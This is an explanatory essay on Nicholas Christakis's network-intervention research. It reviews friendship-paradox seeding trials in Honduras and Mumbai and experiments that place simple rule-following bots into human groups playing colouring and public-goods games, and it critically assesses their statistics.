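# Nicholas Christakis on network interventions: from choosing villagers to placing AI agents

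## Why it matters whom an intervention reaches first

A network intervention is an attempt to change a group's behaviour by using or altering the ties among its members. For example, a health worker might teach a few villagers to purify water and count on them to teach the rest. Nicholas Christakis, a physician and sociologist who directs the Human Nature Lab at Yale University, studies how to make such interventions work. His early trials varied which people received a product or a lesson first, and his later experiments put software agents into groups of people.

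Each member of a network is a node, and a connection between two members is a tie. A node's degree is its number of ties. People sometimes name a friend who does not name them back, so researchers who collect names also count indegree, the number of people who name a given person as a contact. Seeding means giving a product, message or practice to a few people first so that it spreads from them.

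A simple contagion, such as a virus or a piece of news, can spread through a single contact, while a complex contagion needs reinforcement from several. *Diffusing Innovations that Face Opposition*, a book chapter from the University of Pennsylvania's Network Dynamics Group, treats condom use and regular exercise as complex contagions. In its simulations, people can drop the habit when too few of their contacts support it. One popular person may therefore be enough to start a rumour, but an exercise habit may need to start with several people who share friends.

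In the later experiments, a bot is a software agent that acts as a member of a group, usually by following a few fixed rules. Christakis uses the term "hybrid system" for a group in which people and machines interact socially. Some of the experiments use a public-goods game, in which each player can give up some earnings to benefit others. A player earns more by leaving the giving to others, but everyone does better if all give than if nobody does. Researchers can therefore use the game to measure how well a group sustains cooperation.

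### The friendship paradox

Seeding an intervention with well-connected people is difficult because someone has to find them first. Mapping a whole network means asking nearly every member about their contacts, and a vaccination campaign may not have the money or time. The friendship paradox, the fact that people's friends have more friends on average than they do, offers a way to find well-connected people without mapping the whole network.

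A network of four people is enough to show why it matters whom an intervention reaches first. A knows only B. B knows A, C and D, and C and D also know each other.

| Person | Friends | Degree | Average degree of friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 | 3 |
| B | A, C, D | 3 | 1.67 |
| C | B, D | 2 | 2.5 |
| D | B, C | 2 | 2.5 |
| Mean | | 2 | 2.42 |

A person chosen at random from the four has an expected degree of 2. A randomly chosen friend of that person has an expected degree of 29/12, or about 2.42. The gain comes mostly from B, whose chance of being chosen rises from one in four to one in two. B is always the friend chosen when the first person is A, and is chosen half the time when the first person is C or D. The chance of choosing A, who has only one tie, falls from one in four to one in twelve.

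Researchers can find well-connected people without mapping the network. Someone with many ties appears on many people's lists of friends, so asking people to name a friend tends to turn up someone well connected. Nomination targeting uses this by picking people at random, asking each to name friends, and giving the intervention to those friends first.

Kumar, Krackhardt and Feld (2021), in *Interventions with Inversity in Unknown Networks Can Help Regulate Contagion*, work through the same four-person network and point out that "the average number of friends of friends" has two meanings. The figure of 2.42, which they call the local mean, applies when each randomly chosen person supplies one random friend. If every friend of the chosen person has the same fixed chance of becoming a seed, the expected degree is the global mean, which weights each person by their number of ties:

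mean degree + (variance of degree ÷ mean degree) = 2 + (0.5 ÷ 2) = 2.25

The local and global means both exceed 2 here, and both exceed the mean degree in any network where neighbours differ in degree. The global mean depends only on how unequal the degrees are, while the local mean also depends on who knows whom and is largest where hubs connect to people with few other ties. Kumar and colleagues found that a random friend had up to 100 times the degree of a random node in Twitter data, but that the method gained little in California's road network, where junctions hardly differ in degree.

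*Friendship-paradox paradox* (2025) shows that even when people's friends have more ties on average, most people need not be less popular than their friends. In a group of five people who all know one another except for one pair of strangers, the three people outside that pair have four friends each, and their friends average 3.5. Most of the group is better connected than its friends, but the two-step draw still yields 3.7 ties on average against 3.6 for the group, and an organiser choosing seeds needs only that higher average.

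### The dispute over social contagion

Finding well-connected people is useful only if behaviour passes along social ties. Christakis and James Fowler, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, carried out observational studies that seemed to show that it does. Christakis's interest in exploiting networks grew out of those studies.

*The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years* (Christakis and Fowler, 2007) used records from the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed families from a Massachusetts town since 1948. Staff kept handwritten sheets naming each participant's relatives and a close friend, so that they could trace participants between examinations. Christakis and Fowler computerised the sheets and obtained a network of 12,067 people whose weight was measured repeatedly between 1971 and 2003. If someone a participant had named as a friend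 became obese, the participant's own chance of becoming obese was 57% higher. The 95% confidence interval was very wide, from 6% to 123%; the records held only 0.7 friendships per participant. The increase was 171% when two friends had named each other, 40% for siblings and 37% for spouses. They found no effect among neighbours. Compared with a network in which obesity was distributed at random, the risk of obesity was about 45% higher among an obese person's contacts, 20% higher among the contacts' contacts and 10% higher one step further out, with no excess at the fourth step.

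Christakis and Fowler (2008) found a similar pattern for smoking in *The Collective Dynamics of Smoking in a Large Social Network*. A person's chance of smoking was 67% lower if a spouse quit, 36% lower if a friend did and 25% lower if a sibling did. Whole clusters of smokers seemed to stop together, and those who kept smoking moved towards the edge of the network.

Friends can resemble each other without influencing each other, though. People befriend others who are already like them, a tendency sociologists call homophily, and friends share surroundings that may change them both. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently had an injury. The injuries also change their weight. An analyst who sees the friendship and the weights, but not the injuries, would conclude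 that one student's weight had affected the other's.

Christakis and Fowler tried to rule out these alternatives. They adjusted for each friend's earlier weight, because people may choose friends of similar size. They also checked whether the association depended on who had named whom as a friend. A new fast-food restaurant should affect both friends equally, but the association disappeared when a person had been named as a friend and had not named the other in return. Influence therefore seemed to run from the named friend to the person who named them.

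Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, argued that neither step is enough. In their example, Ian and Joey became friends through a love of thrills that nobody recorded, and Joey jumped off a bridge yesterday. Joey's jump is evidence that he loves thrills, the friendship makes it likely that Ian does too, and a love of thrills makes Ian likely to jump tomorrow. Joey's past behavior therefore predicts Ian's future behavior even if neither influences the other. Adjusting for Ian's own past behavior does not remove this correlation, because his past jumps are an imperfect measure of his love of thrills.

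Comparing the directions of ties can also fail. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network with homophily but no influence, and the associations still differed depending on who had named whom. This can happen when the people named differ systematically in the hidden trait from the people who name them, and the trait's relation to the outcome varies across its range. Both conditions are plausible for popularity and weight.

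An intervention that restrains Joey also protects Ian only if Joey influences him. If they just share a taste, it protects Joey alone, and a programme that counted on spillover has wasted its money.

Christakis and Fowler (2011), in *Social Contagion Theory*, conceded that current methods have "known and often unavoidable limitations" and that their models assume no unobserved homophily. They also noted that they had found no spread of health screening with the same models, so the method does not always produce contagion. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the method entirely, but it does not answer the main objection, since a hidden similarity could matter for weight and not for screening. Their better evidence came from a laboratory public-goods game in which cooperative behaviour spread to three degrees of separation. Homophily could not explain this result because the researchers set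 the ties.

Randomised trials offer the same protection in ordinary communities. When researchers assign an intervention at random, the groups being compared have, on average, the same hidden tastes and shared surroundings, so these cannot explain a systematic difference in outcomes. A trial can also directly compare ways of choosing seeds, which is impossible with data on who gained weight after whom.

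### Nominated friends as an early warning

Christakis and Fowler first tested the use of nominated friends on influenza, which is undisputedly contagious. Their 2010 paper, *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, tracked the disease at Harvard College from 1 September to 31 December 2009, during the H1N1 epidemic. Well-connected people should catch an infection sooner, because fewer steps separate them from whoever has it. The study enrolled 319 randomly chosen undergraduates and 425 students whom members of that random group had named as friends. The university health service supplied diagnoses, and from late October the students also reported their symptoms by email twice a week.

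Based on diagnoses, the epidemic ran 13.9 days earlier in the friend group than in the random group (95% confidence interval 9.9 to 16.6). Christakis and Fowler then repeated the analysis using only the data available on each successive day, as a health service would have to. The friends' lead became statistically significant on day 16, 46 days before the estimated peak in daily diagnoses.

The lead was only 3.2 days when measured by self-reported symptoms. Medical staff diagnosed flu in 8% of the sample, or about 60 students, while 32% reported it themselves, so the two-week figure comes from a small number of more serious cases. The existence of a lead is more certain than its length, which Christakis and Fowler expected to vary with the disease and the network.

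Students who rated themselves as popular did not fall ill significantly earlier, but each additional person who named a student as a friend was associated with a diagnosis 5.7 days sooner. This matters for targeting because asking students about their friends was more informative than asking them about their own popularity.

*Disease Surveillance on Complex Social Networks* compares monitoring nominated friends, random people and the most connected people in three networks. The best group to monitor depends on the network, the disease and the purpose of the monitoring, so nominated friends are not always the best choice. For slow-spreading diseases, the most connected people gave the earliest and most accurate warning, although finding them is often impractical.

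The Harvard result also concerns how early flu reaches central people, whereas seeding depends on how well they pass an intervention on. Someone who catches flu early because they have many contacts may be no better than anyone else at persuading those contacts to take vitamins. Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015), with Christakis as senior author, tested this in a randomised trial in Honduran villages, reported in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*.

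### Kinds of network intervention

Choosing seeds is one of several ways to use a network. Valente (2012), in *Network Interventions*, a review by a public-health researcher at the University of Southern California, sorts the methods into four strategies:

- **Individuals.** The organiser picks people for their place in the network. They are often opinion leaders, typically the 10 to 15% with the most nominations, but leaders have a stake in the status quo, and for a controversial change Valente suggests people who bridge separate groups. Another option is people with a low threshold, meaning that they adopt when few of their contacts have. Someone who adopts after two of five contacts has a threshold of 40%.
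- **Segmentation.** A whole group changes at once. This suits practices that are of little use to one person alone, such as a new technical standard in an office.
- **Induction.** The organiser stimulates contact along existing ties, for example through word-of-mouth campaigns or by having drug users recruit other drug users into a health programme.
- **Alteration.** The organiser changes the network itself by adding or removing members, adding or removing ties, or rearranging the ties that exist. Support groups such as Alcoholics Anonymous add new people to a drinker's network.

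Nomination targeting falls under the first heading, and putting a bot into a group counts as alteration. Valente did not claim to know which strategy works best. Medical Xpress (2012) quoted him as saying that the science of using networks to speed up behaviour change "is still in its infancy".

In the lecture abstract *Social Network Interventions*, Christakis divides his laboratory's work differently, by what the experimenter manipulates. Some interventions rewire the connections between people. Others alter contagion, the flow of desirable or undesirable behaviour through existing ties, and the choice of seeds belongs in this group. The rest change people's positions within the structure, so that a different person occupies the centre or the edge. He lists the experiments with hybrid systems alongside all three. Bots can in principle serve any of them, by suggesting new ties, setting an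 example for their neighbours or occupying a chosen position.

The boundaries are less clear in practice. In a 2026 *Nature* article that Christakis's Human Nature Lab lists among its publications, Papamichalis, Forastiere and colleagues report that an educational programme in villages also changed the villagers' social ties.

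## Choosing people to target: the Honduran village trial and later tests

Kim and colleagues ran their trial in August 2012 in Lempira, a mountainous coffee-growing region of Honduras where poor transport isolates villages. They enrolled 5,773 people aged 15 or over in 32 villages. To map each village's network, they showed residents photographs of their neighbours and asked them to identify their spouse, their best friends and the siblings they were friends with. Community leaders had named poor nutrition and diarrhoea as local problems, so the researchers chose multivitamins and chlorine for purifying water as the products to spread.

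### How the trial worked

The researchers sorted the villages into eight blocks of four, matched on size, wealth and existing water-purification habits, and randomised within each block. For each product, they assigned nine villages to each of three targeting methods and left five without the product. Most villages received both products, each through a different method.

In every village that received a product, 5% of the adults got it first. Under random targeting, these were a random 5%. Under indegree targeting, they were the 5% named by the most villagers. Under nomination targeting, they were friends of a random 5%, one picked at random from each person's list. The friends did not know they had been nominated, so feeling chosen cannot explain the results.

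On average, the most-named people had 2.2 times the indegree of random targets, and nominated friends had 1.4 times. If popularity were all that mattered, targeting the most-named people should have worked best.

Each target received the product, a short lesson and four tickets for friends or relatives outside the household. A ticket holder could take the ticket to a local shop, buy the same product for a small fee, and receive four more tickets to pass on. One target could therefore lead to 20 tickets, 4 in the first wave and 16 in the second. Shopkeepers checked names and dates, which let the researchers follow each product from person to person.

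### Results for vitamins and chlorine

| Targeting method | Multivitamin tickets redeemed | Chlorine tickets redeemed |
|---|---|---|
| Nominated friends | 951 of 1,280 (74.3%) | 512 of 940 (54.5%) |
| Random people | 940 of 1,420 (66.2%) | 690 of 1,240 (55.6%) |
| Most-named people | 744 of 1,220 (61.0%) | 995 of 1,780 (55.9%) |

Kim and colleagues report that nomination targeting raised adoption of the vitamins by 12.2% compared with random targeting (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 17.9). That is a relative gain. Villagers redeemed 74.3% of tickets under nomination targeting and 66.2% under random targeting, a difference of 8.1 percentage points. For chlorine, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable.

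The headline result for vitamins is weaker than it looks. The researchers randomised villages, but their main test pooled the tickets from all nine villages under each method and counted every ticket as independent evidence. Tickets in one village share a shop and a shopkeeper, and many descend from the same target. A village with nominated friends had about 142 available tickets on average. If the correlation between tickets in the same village were just 0.05, a figure chosen only for illustration, those tickets would carry as much information as

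142 ÷ (1 + 141 × 0.05) ≈ 18 independent tickets

and the 8.1-point gap would be about 1.6 standard errors wide, too little for statistical significance.

The pooled figure also magnifies what happens in the first wave. Its denominator includes all 20 tickets per target, even second-wave tickets that nobody received because the first-wave ticket went unused, so each unused first-wave ticket counts as five failures. If people redeem a share *r*₁ of first-wave tickets and a share *r*₂ of the second-wave tickets handed out, the pooled rate is *r*₁(1 + 4*r*₂)/5. A 12% rise in first-wave redemption would therefore raise the pooled rate by 12% even if *r*₂ did not change.

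Kim and colleagues also fitted a model that allowed for differences between villages and treated the two waves separately. On any given day, people redeemed outstanding first-wave vitamin tickets at 1.65 times the rate under nomination targeting as under random targeting (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.47). For second-wave tickets the ratio was 1.15, which was not significantly different from 1 (p=0.54). The trial therefore offers reasonable evidence that nominated friends got their contacts to take up the vitamins, but no clear evidence that the advantage reached the contacts' contacts. The first-wave estimate also needs some caution, because the model has 15 village-level terms and only 27 villages.

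The same model undercuts the claim that popular people do worse than random ones. In the pooled test, the most-named people did significantly worse. In the village-level model, their first-wave ratio was 1.29, slightly ahead of random targeting (p=0.20), so the trial does not establish which of the two is better.

The results for knowledge are also hard to interpret. In villages where the researchers used nominated friends to spread vitamins, 30.8% of untargeted people who received tickets scored highly on questions about vitamins, compared with 27.6% under each of the other methods. The difference was significant only after adjustment. But in the adjusted model, vitamin knowledge was also higher where the researchers had used nominated friends to spread chlorine, and that association was slightly stronger. People may have talked about health in general, or the model may have picked up other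 differences between villages.

### Why chlorine and popular people did no better

Chlorine is cheap and familiar in rural Honduras, but people use it mainly to wash clothes. To purify water, a villager has to add three drops to a litre, stir and wait 20 minutes. Vitamins were easy to take and already well regarded, but harder to get. Kim and colleagues suggest that purifying water is a complex contagion, for which a different targeting method might have worked. Before the trial began, they had expected the two products to spread differently, which supports this explanation.

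A redeemed ticket showed only that somebody had collected a bottle. More than 90% of redeemers said they kept using the product, but nobody checked in their homes, and a villager could have used the chlorine for laundry. The two products also differed in cost, familiarity and effort, so it is impossible to tell from the trial which difference mattered.

To explain the result for the popular people, Kim and colleagues point out that well-connected people tend to be friends with one another, so they may keep reaching the same part of a village. Two people with ten friends each, eight of them shared, reach 12 people between them, while two people with seven friends each and none in common reach 14. According to a commentary that *The Lancet* published with the trial, the best seeds would therefore be the group with the most distinct contacts between them, but finding that group generally requires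 the full map that nomination targeting was meant to avoid. The commentary also cites the chlorine result as a sign that planners will struggle to predict which method suits a new product.

A simpler reason may be that people at the centre of a network are less willing to change because more people are watching them. Shakya, Stafford and colleagues (2017) note this possible reluctance in *Exploiting social influence to magnify population-level behaviour change*, the protocol for a larger Honduran trial.

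Hsiao and Christakis (2026), in *The Influence “Paradox”*, re-examined the 2012 villages to see whether the shape of the network mattered. In the nine villages where the most-named people received chlorine, redemption was lower where ties were more concentrated around a few people. For vitamins, the relationship was flat or slightly positive, and one village accounted for most of the slope. They also checked the original explanation, that popular people tend to befriend one another. This tendency had almost no relationship with chlorine redemption, but vitamin redemption was lower where it was stronger.

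Their own explanation is that when most ties lead to a few hubs, the other villagers have too few ties to one another to reinforce a difficult habit. In their simulations, 100 people had an average of seven ties each, and each person adopted a behaviour once 15% of their contacts had. When the behaviour started with the ten best-connected people, everyone adopted it if ties were placed randomly, but only slightly more than half did if ties were heavily concentrated.

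The field evidence for this is thin. Hsiao and Christakis had only nine villages per product. They classed using chlorine as the harder behaviour partly because fewer people took it up, but lower uptake could equally mean that fewer people wanted it.

### Pairs of friends in Mumbai

Giving something useful to a person's friend but not to the person who named the friend can be awkward or unethical. *Algorithms for seeding social networks* (Alexander, Forastiere and colleagues, 2022), a trial on which Christakis was senior author, tested a way to avoid this called pair targeting. It selects half as many people at random and treats each of them together with one friend, so the total number of seeds stays the same.

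The trial covered 2,491 women, each the female head of a household, in 50 near-identical residential buildings in Mumbai. The researchers assigned ten buildings to random targeting, ten to nominated friends, ten to pairs and twenty to no intervention. They targeted 20% of households in the treated buildings. Local beauticians visited twice, 60 days apart, offered free nail and facial treatments, and explained how iron-fortified salt helps prevent anaemia. At each visit they left one half-price coupon for the woman and three for her contacts.

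| Targeting method | Households that redeemed a coupon | Households that bought the salt |
|---|---|---|
| Nominated friends | 13.6% | 21.1% |
| Pairs of friends | 11.2% | 21.7% |
| Random women | 9.1% | 12.7% |
| No intervention | 0% | 6.7% |

Each method was tested in only ten buildings, so the impressive-looking purchase rates are uncertain. Once Alexander and colleagues allowed for differences between buildings, nominated friends beat random women on coupons by 4.5 percentage points (p=0.004), but their 7.3-point lead on purchases was not significant. Pairs had no significant lead on coupons, and their 8.7-point lead on purchases lost significance after adjustment for the women's backgrounds. Neither network method clearly beat the other.

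In the friend-targeted buildings, 13.6% of households redeemed coupons. Targeted households accounted for 11.9 of those percentage points and untargeted households for 1.7. Most of the advantage on coupons therefore came from nominated friends redeeming more coupons themselves, and contagion contributed little. Alexander and colleagues also estimate that untargeted women in these buildings redeemed coupons at a rate 4.3 points higher than untargeted women under random targeting. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the raw figures, because 1.7% of all households is only about 2% of the untargeted ones.

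Targeting pairs produced more spread. Untargeted households accounted for 5.7 of the 11.2 percentage points on coupons and 14.6 of the 21.7 points on purchases. Reinforcement from multiple contacts may be the reason. In the trial's regressions, an untargeted woman was 1.3 points more likely to redeem a coupon if one of her contacts had received the visits, 2.7 points if two contacts who did not know each other had, and 3.8 points if the two knew each other. This order fits complex contagion, but the difference between the last two figures was not significant.

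The outcomes were self-reported. Tata Chemicals, which makes the salt, paid for the intervention, and one of the researchers worked for Tata.

### The larger Honduran trial

For *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, Airoldi and Christakis (2024) enrolled 24,702 people in 176 villages in western Honduras. They varied whether they chose random households or the households of nominated friends, and what share of households they treated (0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 75 or 100%). Except at 0% and 100%, each combination of method and share had 11 villages. Community health workers visited the chosen households monthly for 22 months to teach them about pregnancy, newborn care and childhood illness. The researchers then measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitude and practice among all participants, including those whose households had not been visited.

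For each outcome, the researchers used the fully treated villages as a benchmark to estimate what share of households a programme would have to treat to get a result statistically indistinguishable from treating everyone. For the belief that fathers should accompany mothers to prenatal care, the share was 39% with randomly chosen households and 32% with nominated ones.

| Outcomes | Analysis | Outcomes where nomination did better | Average saving in households |
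|---|---|---|---|
| All 117 | Households assigned to visits | 34 | 7.4% |
| All 117 | Households that received at least 15 visits | 93 | 2.9% |
| The 33 that the visits clearly changed | Households assigned to visits | 12 | 12.3% |
| The 33 that the visits clearly changed | Households that received at least 15 visits | 27 | 5.0% |

In a village of 100 households, nomination lets the programme treat between three and twelve fewer households. When Airoldi and Christakis looked only at results in untargeted households, the strictest test of contagion, the average reduction was 1.5%. They report larger benefits when the programme treats only 5 or 10% of households, as they had expected in the protocol. The nominated friends and the randomly chosen people overlap more as the programme treats more people.

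"Statistically indistinguishable" is an easy standard to meet when data are noisy, as Airoldi and Christakis acknowledge theirs were, because a small programme can then easily look as good as a complete one. For 84 of the outcomes, the programme had no clear effect on the visited households, so there was little improvement to match. The other 33 outcomes are therefore a better guide to whether a small programme can match a complete one.

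The trial adds firmer evidence that effects spread between households. Of 44 practices, 11 showed a significant spillover from directly connected households and 10 showed one from households at least two steps away. The trial also helps explain the chlorine puzzle. Nomination had a larger advantage for outcomes that were easier to change, although the correlation was weak (0.20 across all outcomes and 0.44 across practices). This is a little surprising because nominated seeds were closer together in the network than random seeds, which should have helped with behaviours that need reinforcement.

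Neither this trial nor the one in Mumbai compared its method with targeting the most-named people. The evidence that nominated friends are better targets than the most popular people still comes from the vitamin half of the 2012 experiment.

### The case for a few more random seeds

Instead of mapping the network, a planner could spend the money on extra seeds chosen at random. In *Just a Few Seeds More*, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025) analyze this idea using the independent cascade model, in which each newly informed person has one chance to inform each contact. They prove that, across a broad range of random networks, either a random set with a few more seeds spreads the information further than the best possible smaller set, or even the best seeds do not spread it far.

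To see why, suppose in a simplified example that half of a village belongs to a well-connected core, and news that reaches anyone in the core soon reaches all of it. An expert with a map can be certain of placing a seed there, but five random seeds all miss the core only once in 32 tries, and seven only once in 128. Once one seed lands in the core, the others add little, however well chosen. If people rarely pass the news on, no such core exists for the expert to target. Stanford GSB (2018), describing an earlier version of the work, gave an example in which seven random seeds reached about as many people as five optimal ones.

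The main reply is that the model assumes simple contagion. In a complex contagion, it takes several contacts to persuade someone, and randomly chosen seeds may have no friends in common, so adding two more may persuade nobody. *Seeding with Costly Network Information* (2019) adds that the extra-seeds result holds on average over random networks and for large cascades, so it is not guaranteed to hold in a particular village. The paper also treats the choice as a matter of degree, since an organiser can ask fewer questions about who knows whom and use more seeds to compensate. In its simulations, network information was less useful with ten seeds than with two.

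This reply supports clustered seeds and pairs more than it supports nominated friends. Airoldi and Christakis found that nomination helps most with things that are easy to adopt, and extra random seeds should also work best for those. The better defence of nomination is that it avoids most of the expense of collecting network data, which is what Akbarpour and colleagues mainly argue against.

In the larger Honduran trial, based on the visits households actually received, a programme using random households had to treat about three more households in every hundred to match one using nominated friends, or five more for the outcomes that the visits clearly changed. The objection is right that a modest number of extra seeds can replace targeting, but whether they should depends on the cost of each seed.

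### Questions for a planner

A planner should first consider how hard the behaviour is to adopt. For news or a welcome product such as vitamins, choosing nominated friends and adding a few extra random seeds are both reasonable. For a demanding habit, pairs of friends are worth trying, though the evidence for them comes from one trial of a discounted salt. Treating more households may matter more than choosing them cleverly. In the larger Honduran trial, practices improved more than knowledge did as the share of treated households rose. A small pilot would help, because the vitamin result would have been a poor guide to the chlorine result.

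A full network map is hard to justify on this evidence. Kim and colleagues interviewed nearly every adult to find the most-named people, who then did not clearly outperform people picked at random. Maps also contain errors, and *Non-robustness of diffusion estimates on networks with measurement error* (2024) shows that a few missing ties can make a forecast of where something will spread badly wrong, because it can pass through an unrecorded tie into a part of the network that looks unreachable on the map. Being well connected also matters less when people can hear about a product elsewhere. Rossman and Fisher (2021), in *Network hubs cease to be influential*, found that the advantage of starting with hubs disappears with even a little advertising. Network targeting may therefore work better in isolated villages than in a city with billboards.

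The choice between nomination and random seeding then depends mostly on how much each extra seed costs. In the larger Honduran trial, each household was due 22 visits, so targeting three fewer households in a village of a hundred would save 66 visits, which easily justifies asking people to name a friend. If a seed costs no more than a leaflet, the planner may as well give leaflets to more people chosen at random.

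## Placing bots in a group: position, behaviour and ties

Like the village trials, Christakis's bot experiments try to change a whole group by acting on a few of its members, but they give researchers more control. Villagers may lose interest in a lesson or never mention it to anyone, while a bot follows its rule at every turn of the experiment. Researchers can also vary that rule from group to group.

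In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), Shirado and Christakis write that they "focus on network interventions", and cite Valente's review for the term. Hirokazu Shirado, a former robotics engineer now at Carnegie Mellon University, was Christakis's graduate student. From 2019 to 2023, Christakis led a project on where to put bots and how to program them, according to the NOMIS Foundation's *Using Social AI to Modify Collective Behavior in Realistic Networks*.

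Christakis prefers to keep the bots' programming simple. In an interview with the podcaster Sam Harris, transcribed in StationLM's *What Is Technology Doing to Us?* (2026), he described his laboratory's work as "dumb AI to supplement human interaction", as opposed to very intelligent AI that replaces human thought. He compared the bots to platinum, a catalyst that helps other substances react.

### The colouring game

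Shirado and Christakis took the first step in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (2017). They recruited 4,000 people online for 230 networks of 20 nodes. Each player chose green, orange or purple, could switch at any time, and saw only the colours of direct neighbours. A group succeeded when no two neighbours had the same colour. Players earned a bonus of up to $3 that shrank with time and disappeared after five minutes, so everyone wanted the same result.

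Every network had a solution, but a group could get stuck when reaching it required a move that did not look useful. Suppose Ana and Ben are neighbours and both are green. Each also has one orange and one purple neighbour, and nobody else is in conflict. If Ana turns orange, she ends her conflict with Ben but starts one with her orange neighbour, so she has no reason to move. Ben is in the same position. But if Ana moves anyway, and her orange neighbour has no other ties, that neighbour can turn purple and solve the puzzle.

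In most conditions, three bots replaced three of the people. The researchers placed the bots at the three best-connected nodes, the three least-connected nodes or random nodes. Every 1.5 seconds, a bot switched to the colour least common among its neighbours, or kept its colour if no other was less common. Some bots also had noise, meaning they picked a colour at random in 10% or 30% of their turns. A third of random picks repeat the current colour, so a bot that would otherwise have kept its colour made a random change about every 22 seconds at 10% noise and every 7.5 seconds at 30%.

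The table gives the number of groups that succeeded and, in brackets, the median time in seconds. Unsolved games count as 300 seconds.

| Position of the bots | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-connected nodes | 12 of 20 (170.6) | 17 of 20 (103.1) | 10 of 20 (298.1) |
| Random nodes | 9 of 20 (300.0) | 11 of 20 (269.1) | 10 of 20 (297.3) |
| Least-connected nodes | 10 of 20 (267.2) | 13 of 20 (159.3) | 14 of 20 (70.6) |

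Without bots, 20 of 30 groups succeeded, with a median time of 232.4 seconds. Bots with 10% noise at the best-connected nodes cut the median time by more than half. They helped most in networks with few possible solutions.

In another condition, the researchers fixed three central nodes at colours taken from a known solution, and 18 of 20 groups succeeded. The noisy bots did about as well and did not require anyone to solve the puzzle in advance.

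### How the effect reached people with no bot neighbour

Central bots without noise reduced the number of conflicts, but the conflicts that no single move could fix lasted longer. With 30% noise, those conflicts were shorter, but there were more conflicts overall. Only the 10% noise level reduced both the total number of conflicts and the duration of the ones that no single move could fix.

A bot's random move can help people it has no tie to. It may prompt a neighbour to change colour, which changes the mix of colours that the neighbour's other contacts see. One of them may then have a move that ends a conflict elsewhere. Shirado and Christakis found that pairs of people with no bot neighbour also spent less time in standoffs. But that measure adds up time over the whole game, so it will fall whenever games end sooner.

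The bots also changed how people played. In the study's regression, each neighbouring bot with 10% noise raised by about 20% the odds that a person would make a move that increased conflicts. Players at the edge of the network became less likely to make such moves, while central players became more flexible, and standoffs became shorter across the network. Christakis (2019), in *How AI Will Rewire Us*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, wrote less accurately that flexibility spread through the network to people with no direct connection to the bots.

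People did not enjoy the help. The noisier the bots, the less satisfied their neighbours were with them.

### How strong the colouring result is

Only one of the nine bot conditions beat the groups without bots (p=0.015). An overall test found differences among the conditions (p=0.024). But a standard correction for nine comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0056, and 0.015 is above that. When Shirado and Christakis adjusted for the number of solutions each network had, the p-value fell to 0.005, just below the corrected threshold.

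The evidence that bots helped is mostly about speed, because the success rate of 17 in 20 with bots is not significantly different from the 20 in 30 for people alone (p≈0.20 by Fisher's exact test). In seven of the nine conditions, groups with bots succeeded less often than groups without them. Across all nine, their success rate was 59%, against 67% for people alone. Adding bots therefore did not help in general, and the case for them depends on one combination of noise and position.

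Christakis put the result more strongly in his *Atlantic* essay, writing that groups with mistake-prone bots "consistently outperformed" groups whose bots made no mistakes. This is true of bots with 10% noise, which beat bots with no noise in all three positions, but bots with 30% noise did worse than bots with no noise at the best-connected nodes. A reader could also easily misread the sentence as saying that groups with bots consistently did better than people alone.

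Repeating the experiment with more groups would settle much of this, but the Human Nature Lab's list of AI papers includes no such study. *Random Choices can Facilitate the Solving of Collective Network Coloring Problems* (2021) extends the idea to groups of only artificial agents, so it cannot confirm the effect on people.

### Why central positions worked for bots and not for villagers

In the 2012 Honduran trial, the most-named villagers were not clearly better targets than randomly chosen ones. In the commentary *Occasional errors can benefit coordination*, the University of Nottingham economist Gächter (2017) attributes the central bots' influence to their having more human neighbours. A bot showed each change of colour to all its neighbours. Popular villagers also had more contacts, but the trial gave every target four tickets, so a villager with eight friends could give tickets to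 only half of them.

Popular villagers may also have been reluctant to change, whereas a bot always follows its rule. The bots made up 15% of their networks, three times the share of adults the researchers targeted in Honduras.

The tasks also differ: a family can take vitamins whatever its neighbours do, but a colouring is finished only when every pair of neighbours has different colours. A well-connected node must differ from more neighbours, so a poor choice of colour there can hold up much of the network.

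The results of the two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Groups with central bots that had no noise or 30% noise did no better than groups of people alone, and across all noise levels, groups with central bots were not significantly faster than those with randomly placed bots (p=0.11). Groups with very noisy bots at the least-connected nodes had the lowest median time in the experiment, 70.6 seconds, although six of those 20 groups never finished. A central position seems to be useful only when the person or bot there behaves in the right way, which researchers can guarantee for a bot.

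### Bots that offer to change ties

Everyone in the colouring game had the same interest. Gächter pointed out that people might refuse to make a move that helps the group if they would lose something locally. The 2020 experiment used a public-goods game to test such a conflict of interest.

Shirado and Christakis recruited 1,024 people for 64 groups of 16. Players started with $1 and played 30 rounds. In each round, a player either cooperated, paying 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents, or defected, paying and giving nothing. In a group where everyone has five neighbours, each player earns 25 cents a round if everyone cooperates. A lone defector earns 50 cents, and if everyone defects, nobody earns anything.

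After each round, a random 5% of pairs got a chance to make or break a tie. One member of the pair decided alone, knowing whether the other had just cooperated. In the main experiment, each player also had a tie to one bot, and some of the bots offered extra chances to change ties with other people. Players could decline these offers. The bots always cooperated, except for one set that played tit-for-tat.

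| Offer made by the bots | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Make or break a tie with a random person | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Make a tie with a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Break a tie with a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that cooperated or played tit-for-tat without offering to change ties made little difference, and cooperation still declined.

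The payoffs help explain why introductions failed. A defector who accepts an introduction to a cooperator gains 10 cents a round, while the cooperator pays 5 cents more and gets nothing back. Breaking such a tie has the opposite effect. A cooperator with five neighbours, three of whom cooperate, receives 30 cents and pays 25. Dropping one defector raises the cooperator's gain from 5 cents to 10 and costs the defector 10. Cooperators came to earn more than defectors only in the groups whose bots offered to break ties with defectors.

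Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Interdisciplinary Case Study*, call this the first intervention they know of that raises cooperation above its starting level. The rise of 19 percentage points probably overstates the effect, because these groups happened to start low. Measured from the average starting rate across the six main conditions (68.2%), the rise is about 11 points.

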